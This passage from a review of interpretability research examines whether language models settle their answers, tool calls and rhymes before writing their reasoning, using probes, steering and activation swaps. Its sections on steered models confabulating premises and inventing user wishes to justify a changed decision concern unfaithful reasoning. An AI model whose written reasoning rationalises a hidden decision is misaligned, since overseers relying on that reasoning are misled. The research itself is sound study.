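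The ellipsis rarely changed an answer, so the models could usually do without the text, but they may not have had the answer before the text would have started. On logical deduction, the ellipsis changed only 6% of answers even though the early probe was fairly weak. After the ellipsis, the model still processes the words "So, the best answer is:", and it can work out the answer during those forward passes. Xu and colleagues' results also suggested that a model able to answer immediately may not have worked it out yet when it is about to write "Okay".

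The last column is the hardest to reconcile with the model having committed to an answer in advance. On anachronisms, the early probe predicts the answer almost perfectly, but wrong reasoning overturned 68% of the answers, and more than half for every model. Cox and colleagues describe the models as highly robust to these changes, which fits social chemistry much better than anachronisms. If changing a few words can reverse an answer, the evidence supports calling it an early expectation rather than a commitment.

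### Steering towards the wrong answer

For the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the opposite answer. They steered at the layer where the probe worked best and raised the strength in steps of 2, up to 20. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to $w$, and drew a new one for each question.

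They report that steering along $w$ flipped more than half of the answers, and that it flipped more than random vectors did for every model and task. The gap was largest for the biggest model in each family, mainly because random vectors had less effect on those models.

The random vectors still flipped many answers. Their flip rate generally levelled off around 50%, as expected if the model had lost track of the question and was guessing between two options. Stronger steering also produced more text without a readable answer, so most of the experiments ended before α reached 20. Large vectors clearly damage the models' reasoning, but this general damage can't explain a flip rate well above 50%, because guessing would leave about half of the answers correct.

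GPT-5-mini then sorted the flipped responses by whether they contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed:

- **False premise, valid conclusion ("confabulation").** Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered model equated it with whistleblowing, called that commendable and answered "yes".
- **True premises, unsupported conclusion ("non-entailment").** A model correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest" as implausible.
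- **False premise and unsupported conclusion ("hallucination").** In the worst cases the text was gibberish, including an invented word, "choyevness".

Cox and colleagues use the first two types to answer two objections. They argue that if steering merely damaged reasoning, the models couldn't invent premises so well suited to the wrong conclusion. They also argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the written reasoning, because in the limes example the answer flipped even though the reasoning remained correct.

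Both arguments have some force, but they apply to a minority of the flips. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 responses twice, and the two rounds agreed on 81.5% of the labels. In the first round, it labeled 47 responses as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as hallucination. It called the other five sound, which must be a mistake, because every answer in the set was wrong. The hallucinations, more than half of the sample, had a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow from it. General damage to the model would also produce such responses, and their share rose with steering strength.

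The vector may also work partly by making certain words more likely. When Cox and colleagues multiplied $w$ and its opposite by the output table, the top tokens included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social chemistry. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer. This is a weaker claim than their abstract's, which says that models "often determine their answer before generating CoT", because a model could represent an iPhone in 1945 as implausible without yet determining its answer.

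### Decisions to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's pre-generation state shows if it will call a tool, which is an outside program such as a search engine or a weather service. Their main models were the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In When2Call, each prompt gives a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The other benchmark combines two parts of BFCL, a standard test of tool use. In one part a listed tool fits the request, and in the other none does.

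Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the model's choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the probes did noticeably worse, but by the end they were almost perfect. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, which would explain the dip. A less interesting possibility is that the information sits at other token positions. The model prepares its response at the last prompt token, but 5% into the reasoning it may be restating the request.

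They steered the model on 100 new examples in each direction. Where it had called a tool, they pushed it towards not calling one ("suppress"), and where it hadn't, they pushed it towards calling one ("inject"). The table shows their strongest setting, α = 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the activations are much larger. Qwen3-4B can also run with its thinking mode off. The last two columns give the average number of reasoning tokens the model wrote on the same examples before steering.

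| Model and benchmark | Direction | Flipped, thinking on | Flipped, thinking off | Original length, flipped cases | Original length, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Suppress | 49% | 18% | 537 | 208 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Inject | 62% | 29% | 420 | 158 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Suppress | 26% | 20% | 442 | 266 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Inject | 53% | 27% | 431 | 307 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Suppress | 11% | – | 1,062 | 678 |
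| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Inject | 21% | – | 542 | 261 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Suppress | 58% | – | 623 | 259 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Inject | 79% | – | 716 | 709 |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79% for flipped decisions, but weaker settings flipped as few as 3% with thinking on. In most of the experiments at full strength, most decisions did not change.

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true from false conclusions in logic puzzles. It changed no decisions in any model or benchmark. This is good evidence that the tool-call vector has a specific effect, although the control tested only one direction, while Cox and colleagues drew a new random vector for every question. A rate of exactly zero is slightly surprising, because if the models sampled their words at random, as they normally do, a few borderline decisions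 should have changed by chance.

The steered reasoning often contained bad arguments for the new action. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, its original response was that it couldn't play music. Its steered reasoning mentioned the same mismatch, but concluded that the right move was to set the volume to 100. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered and original responses, and agreed on a category for 62% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the experiment. Where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on 58 cases and labeled 53 of them "confabulated support", meaning that the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes.

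Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the written reasoning rationalises a decision made elsewhere. But the choice of examples makes invention likely whatever the cause, because a model can hardly argue for a tool call without making something up when no listed tool fits or the user has left out necessary details. The volume example can also be read as the model reasoning its way to a bad idea and then acting on it, which is the ordinary causal order.

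### Information already in the prompt

The prompt usually makes clear whether a suitable tool exists. In the BFCL experiment, the two groups of examples differ in this respect, and on When2Call an empty tool list rules out a call. A classifier that only compared the request with the tool descriptions could therefore predict many of the model's choices. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.90 could be achieved from the prompt text alone. Cox and colleagues don't report one either, and a text classifier would probably do well on their questions about iPhones in 1945.

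*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a text-only baseline for a related question, which tool a request needs. On a benchmark with ten similar candidate tools, readings from the last prompt token identified the right tool for 43% to 77% of requests, depending on the model. A small text encoder given only the request was right for 75%.

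To separate the model's choice from the content of the request, Wu and colleagues then gave each model the same request with the same tools listed in two different orders, and looked at the cases where the answer changed. A method that ignores the order can't predict these changes. For Gemma 3 4B, the prediction from internal states matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times, so those states carried information about the choice. The counts were 76 to 76 for Qwen 3 4B and 92 to 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, too close to pass the test set in advance. Reading Qwen's internal states after the opening words of its answer gave a better result, but Wu and colleagues tried this only after seeing the first result.

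Researchers could run a similar test on the decision to call a tool. When2Call includes the correct action for every example, so they could check whether the early probe predicts the model's mistakes, such as calling a tool when none fits. A probe that mostly tracked the prompt's description of the tools would fail to predict those mistakes.

A model can also fail to act on a strong early signal. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes that predicted whether a model would fail a task without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools. Probes can predict the tool call itself, too. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes linear probes for whether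 a model will call a tool on arithmetic and factual questions. The correlation between their predictions and the model's choices was 0.4 or more across many layers and token positions.

### "Decided first, reasoned after"

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't repair the main weakness in the steering evidence, which is where the researchers added the vector. In the formula that Cox and colleagues give, steering begins at the first position *after* the prompt and continues at every token the model writes:

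$$x'_t = x_t + \alpha w \qquad \text{for every } t > t_0$$

The probe reads the model's state at $t_0$, the last prompt token. The experiment leaves that state unchanged. In a flipped run, the state still contains any initial leaning towards the correct answer, but the model gives the wrong one. This shows that the direction matters while the model writes and that the early state alone doesn't determine the answer. It doesn't show that the original early state caused the original answer.

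Esakkiraja and colleagues add their vector both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the hundreds of tokens that follow. They don't measure the contribution of each stage separately.

Because the steering vector keeps acting while the model writes, non-entailment is also weaker evidence that the model chose its answer in advance. In the limes example, the vector was still acting when the model wrote its final answer, so it could have influenced that choice directly, without any earlier commitment. Confabulation is equally consistent with the vector changing the premises and the answer following from them. The two kinds of error suggest that steering can affect the answer both through the written reasoning and directly, but neither requires the model to have decided before it began writing.

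Some of the tool-call results suggest that the vector acts while the model is writing. If it mainly changed an early decision, it should work at least as well when the model acts without reasoning first. But in all four comparisons at the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B flipped less often with thinking off, although the vector may fit the two modes differently. In all eight rows of the table, the model had also originally reasoned for longer in the cases that flipped, though the difference in the last row was very small. Longer reasoning could mean that the choice was close, or it could give the vector more tokens to act on.

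Sun and colleagues changed decisions by adding text rather than editing the activations directly. Their method reads the probe and then starts the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Across six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The Llama models partly ignored the sentence, but it often changed what the other models did next.

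A cleaner test is to change the state at the last prompt token only once. Wu and colleagues did this for the choice of tool. They averaged the states from two or three requests per tool, took the difference between two tools' averages and added 0.7 times that difference to the state. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Adding random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most 3 of 210 pairs.

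They also checked whether the vector did anything besides make the new tool's name more likely, a control that both of the other studies lack. In the last layer, it apparently didn't. In the middle layers of three models, it switched more calls than a vector built only to raise the name's score. When they removed the part of the vector that raises the scores of tool names, 92% to 100% of the switches in those layers remained.

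However, their prompts already included the start of the answer, so the model wrote the tool's name next. The experiment shows that the early state can control an immediate choice, but not whether its influence survives several hundred tokens of reasoning. Researchers could test this by making the same single edit before a full chain of thought, then pasting the reasoning from that steered run into an unsteered one. If the answer still flipped, the effect would be coming through the text. If it flipped only when the early state had changed, there would be a much stronger case that the model had committed to an answer before reasoning. Researchers could make this edit at a single position with activation patching, which has already been used to look for planned words.

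### Reasoning models and late reversals

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The early probe was considerably weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC was still above 0.9. Steering had almost no effect compared with random vectors, even on anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well.

Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because training rewards them for reasoning that leads to correct answers. Another possible reason is GPT-OSS-20B's mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some of the model's feed-forward networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought it would need a different technique. Their results for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B show that steering can work on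 reasoning models. Cox and colleagues still expect reasoning models to rationalise at times, since re-deriving an answer the model is already confident about wastes computation.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study, reports a case where the internal reading differs from the final answer. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Out of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving, nine of them with thinking mode on.

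Jo read the activations with an "activation oracle", a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked it whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". Given activations from unrelated text, the oracle usually answered "drive", and answered "walk" only 17% of the time. Given activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving.

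Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the reading came from the position immediately before the recommendation, when most of the reasoning was over. If "walk" had already been settled at that point, five of those six responses should have ended differently. The oracle may have detected the more prominent option, or the decision may have been visible in a layer that Jo didn't read. The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. It identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases with the walk-or-drive question, but in only 2 of 16 with an open question about what answer the model would give, even when the activations included the answer's own tokens. One question and six correct responses are too few to estimate how often models reverse an early leaning.

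## Swapping internal states to find planned words

Wu and colleagues showed that a single change to the internal state at the last prompt token can change which tool a model names next. It is harder to show that this state controls a word the model writes several tokens later. Researchers have tested this by changing internal states at one position, often by swapping in states from another run, and checking whether the later word changes. Most were following up on probing studies, which had made planning look common.

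### Future words that a probe can read

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether upcoming text could be recovered from a single activation vector of GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the vector at "in" from one layer to the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about". If the model then wrote "New York City", that vector must have carried the information.

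This worked best when the unrelated prompt was replaced with ten vectors trained to bring out what the transplanted state contained. The method then predicted later tokens with just over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other.

The test is easier than it sounds because the model received the correct tokens in between. For example, it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Accuracy for the token after next ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. Much of the signal may therefore come from names and stock phrases that are nearly certain once they have begun, and Pal and colleagues didn't describe the result as planning.

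Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, did make that claim. They trained small neural networks on the activations that produce the first output token, and predicted six properties of the whole response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
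- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The probes beat guessing on all six, even when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. By their definition, any non-trivial prediction of this kind shows that the model plans its response. But a probe might beat guessing without detecting a plan. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck than a camel, so a probe may predict the duck just by detecting the pond.

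### Swapping the state behind the prediction

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether a model uses the animal that a probe can read from its internal states. They asked models to continue 1,000 opening sentences from children's stories, each with one sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories whose continuations introduced one of the four most common animals and trained a probe on the last prompt token.

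For Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. F1 combines the share of a probe's guesses that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Random guessing among four equally common animals would give 0.25. The probes also did fairly well on two Qwen-3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but scored below 0.5 on the others.

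Hanna and Ameisen then paired each story with another that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the first story's prompt, they replaced the activations in every layer with those from the second story's prompt. This replaced everything a probe could read at that position, so if the model had stored its choice of animal there, the second story's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in more than 70% of cases the animal didn't change.

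This is good evidence that the readable signal at the last prompt token has little influence on which animal the model writes. It doesn't rule out a choice stored elsewhere, because later tokens could still attend to the first story's opening sentence. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models planned the animal at all, since the words before it usually fit many animals. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" enters a garage, but a cat could also be small and curious.

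### Two conditions for planning

Being able to predict a word isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of the planned word to meet two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

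The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. If a model represents Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", the model is planning forward. But it doesn't need to represent Austin to write "is", so it probably isn't planning backward.

Their simplest test of both conditions uses "a" and "an". The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" leads to "an accountant". To choose "an" for the right reason, the model must already represent the noun, or at least its first sound.

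### Building a feature circuit

To look for such a representation, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder reads the layer's input $h$, turns it into a long list of features $z$, and uses them to predict the layer's output:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training keeps most features at zero on any one input, which encourages each feature to respond to a single concept. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely.

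A feature circuit links these features into an account of one output. For the accountant prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the model and replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder. Add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output stays the same for this prompt.
2. Fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in this run. The effect of one feature on a later one then becomes a simple multiplication.
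3. Start from the output "an" and work backwards, calculating how much each earlier feature contributed.
4. Remove the weak contributors, then label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the circuit predicts.

The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ in step 3 is

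$$w_{s\to t} = a_s\,(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ the vector it writes, $e_t$ the vector the target reads, and $J$ the fixed path between them. If an "accountant" feature has an activation of 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of a "say *an*" feature.

In the circuit for Qwen-3 14B, accounting features become active at the final "is". They activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an".

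### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The two smallest models always wrote "a", which was correct for the 353 descriptions (77%) that need it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an" when it was needed, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80% of those cases.

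The researchers then set the planning features to zero, which made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default. Boosting random features didn't help.

To test whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect passes through other features, such as those for "say *an*". This example is some of the clearest evidence of how a planned word influences an earlier one, although the two words are next to each other.

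They repeated the test with other kinds of agreement:

| Choice | Example | Result for the rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1" | The two smallest models fail; models with 8 billion parameters or more are always right |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | "el pulpo" (the octopus) | Larger models do better, but none gets more than 60% right |

On the first task, small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number when they had to write it, but didn't use it to choose the verb. A correct final answer therefore doesn't show that a model worked it out in advance. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to match the verb.

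The Spanish test found few planning features to change. A small test used Chinese measure words, which depend on the following noun much as "loaf" depends on "bread". Swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the best.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. The researchers used questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and averaged the model's activations for each answer. When they added the difference between the two averages at the question mark alone, the article changed along with the noun. However, one average came from questions answered with "an" and the other from questions answered with "a", so the added vector could encode the article directly. Hanna and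 Ameisen's test addresses this problem by holding the other features fixed, so their evidence is stronger, although it covers fewer models.

### Two ways to write a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the model must write several words before it reaches the rhyme. But a good rhyme doesn't show that the model planned it. If the first line ends in "fright", the model can write most of the second line before computing a rhyme, then use attention to retrieve "fright" and produce a rhyming word such as "night".

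A planning model would choose "night" earlier and write the line to end on it. The line break between "fright" and the new line is a natural place to store that choice. When the prompt ends there, the line break is the last position in the pre-generation state.

Two tests help distinguish planning from looking back at the rhyme word. The first is to swap the state at the line break while leaving the rhyme word alone. If the ending changes, the model uses rhyme information stored at the line break. The second is to check whether the words before the new ending also change to lead up to it.

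Reading a particular word from the activations, such as "night", would add to a forecast, but reading only its sound would not. Anyone who reads a line ending in "fright" can already predict that the next will end in "-ight".

### A planned rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found particular planned words in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once. Their prompt was a line about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

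Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a word several words ahead.

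In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at different positions, but it affected the ending only at the line break. They also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. For example, one poem about moonlight ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".

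The suppression result is better evidence of the model's normal behaviour than the 70% figure, because suppressing "rabbit" removes something that was already there. Adding "green" to a poem that needs a different rhyme shows only that the internal state at the line break can control the ending, not that it usually does. However, the evidence for suppression comes from a few examples, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

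### Where open models store the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines that a larger Qwen model had written. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its circuits show little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Instead, the model mostly retrieves the rhyme sound late in the line, when features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention to the end of the first line.

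Boosting the "near the end" features made models with more than 0.6 billion parameters produce the rhyme more than two tokens too early. Suppressing these features cut the models' success rate to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed.

The researchers also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, and it meets their first condition. But a model that doesn't plan ahead, and uses the first line's rhyme features only when it generates the rhyming word, would also switch, because the swap changes those features.

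In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first trained linear probes to predict the model's rhyming word from its state at either the line break or the first word of the new line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the line-break probes did clearly better. In ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

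They then used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They replaced the state at one position in every layer and counted how often the ending switched to the other rhyme. Each figure is based on 100 completions, 20 for each of five pairs.

| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
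| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at its line break. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a probe can detect the rhyme there, but replacing the state almost never changes the ending. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may passively pick up this information by attending to the rhyme word, without the model using it later.

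When single layers were swapped in Gemma-3-27B, the position where a swap could change the line's ending shifted from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Swapping the best single layer at the line break redirected 63% of the endings, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of prompts.

They traced this handoff to five attention heads. They first ran the "fright" prompt, replacing only the state at its rhyme word with the one for "fear", and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an unaltered run of the "fright" prompt. This redirected 57% of the endings, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. The same procedure with random sets of heads redirected none.

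This experiment is good evidence that the model's internal state at the line break helps determine the rhyme. But these prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would have written a different opening to prepare for the rhyme.

Steering produces similar results. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all 23 of their models by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter one doesn't.

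### A stress test on small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break, the model often wrote that word immediately. In one version of the experiment, Gemma 2 2B began the new line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymed with the original poem.

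These lines show how easily a success measure can mislead. Steering raised the number of lines ending in the new rhyme group from 21 to 38, which could be mistaken for a small planning effect. Some of those lines repeated the added word or ended on it. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the word, the count was 17 without steering and 0 with it.

Features can miss a plan, so Jacopin also swapped whole states. Jacopin took two poems that were identical up to the last word of their third line, and replaced the state at the following line break in one poem, in every layer, with the state from the other. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. That difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The two line-break states differed, so they carried some information about the word before them,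 but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin describes the Claude result as "not recovered" rather than refuted. That seems right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far more capable than the four small models, and Jacopin swapped whole states in only one of them. Still, Jacopin's results and Ma and Rui's table together make it unlikely that small open models usually store their rhymes at the line break.

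### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of each couplet's second line, one that the model wrote normally and one that it wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both and had the model fill it in with the steering on. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, which suggests that the model had changed its words without making them fit the new ending any better.

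Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, so that only the remaining words could suggest the rhyme. Every model they tested still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme at close to the normal rate.

One of their examples shows how both results could be true. The first line ends in "brick", and Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards an "-ain" rhyme, it favoured "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". The first five words of the two continuations are the same, and "sun and" makes "rain" an obvious next word even for someone who hasn't seen the first line.

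The tests also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and these strong cues could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both cues.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over short phrases. Some Qwen-3 circuits contain a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes added a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" when the "dream" feature was boosted. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the surrounding text to it.

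A model could do all of this without planning before the line begins, by attending to "brick" when it is two or three words from the end and choosing a phrase that leads to a rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. Copying just these heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples.

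The word "like" in Claude's rabbit line is therefore unusual, because it comes three words before the end and Lindsey and colleagues traced it to a particular planned noun that was already active at the line break.

### What feature circuits leave out

Fixing the attention patterns makes circuits much easier to calculate, but the circuits then can't explain why a model attends to one position rather than another. How the model directs its attention is a large part of the mechanism for rhyming. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits showed rhyme information moving from the first line to the second, but the researchers needed separate experiments to find out what directed attention to the first line. In one experiment, they redirected five attention heads away from the end of that line, and the models rhymed less often.

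The transcoders also miss parts of the model's computation. Error terms keep the calculation accurate, but nobody can label what those terms contain. In the Chinese test, many circuits had no feature for the specific measure word, although the interventions suggested that some intermediate step existed. So a missing feature is weak evidence that the model has no plan.

Each circuit covers a single prompt, because the error terms and attention patterns change with the input. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. Hanna and Ameisen built couplet circuits only for lines that the model had rhymed.

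The main limitation of these analyses for prediction is that they start from a known output. Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" backwards after the model had written it. Hanna and Ameisen did the same for rhyming words, with the rest of the second line already in place. A forecast would have to use only the features active at the line break. In the carrot poem, those features would have given a shortlist that included both "rabbit" and "habit". In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word.

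## Testing whether an unwritten step was computed

A model answering "b = 2 + 3, a = 4 + b, what is a?" may never write the 5, so researchers may not be able to check that step in the text, as they can with a planned rhyme. To show that the model computed the 5, they have to rule out that it stored the 2 and the 3 without adding them. Questions about facts are easier to start with because the unwritten step is a name that the prompt doesn't contain.

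### Facts that take two steps

Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and his mother's name was Lula. A model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by combining these two facts, which requires it to recall Stevie Wonder first. Researchers call such an intermediate name the bridge entity.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each half of this process in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts. For the first half, they multiplied the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" by the output table to score the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Changes such as replacing "Thriller" with "Superstition" raised this score in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the second half, they edited the activations to raise the score further, which moved the model's predictions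 closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases.

Both halves worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. But if the halves were unrelated and worked 70% and 60% of the time, both would work in 42% of cases, so the average isn't evidence that recalling the singer leads the model to use that information. Results varied widely by kind of question. For up to 23% of the 52 kinds, both halves worked more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first half but not on the second.

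A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model computed both steps, because it can take a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that associates Johansson with the United States can answer correctly without recalling that she was born in 1984.

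Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, first excluded questions that the model could answer from only part of the prompt. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then copied activations from the remaining questions into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what they represent. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, descriptions of activations from the end of "Imagine" named the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) in 46% of cases, first at layer 9 of 32 on average. Descriptions of activations from the last token of the question named the final answer in 74% of cases, first at around layer 14. This order is consistent with the model finding John Lennon and then his spouse.

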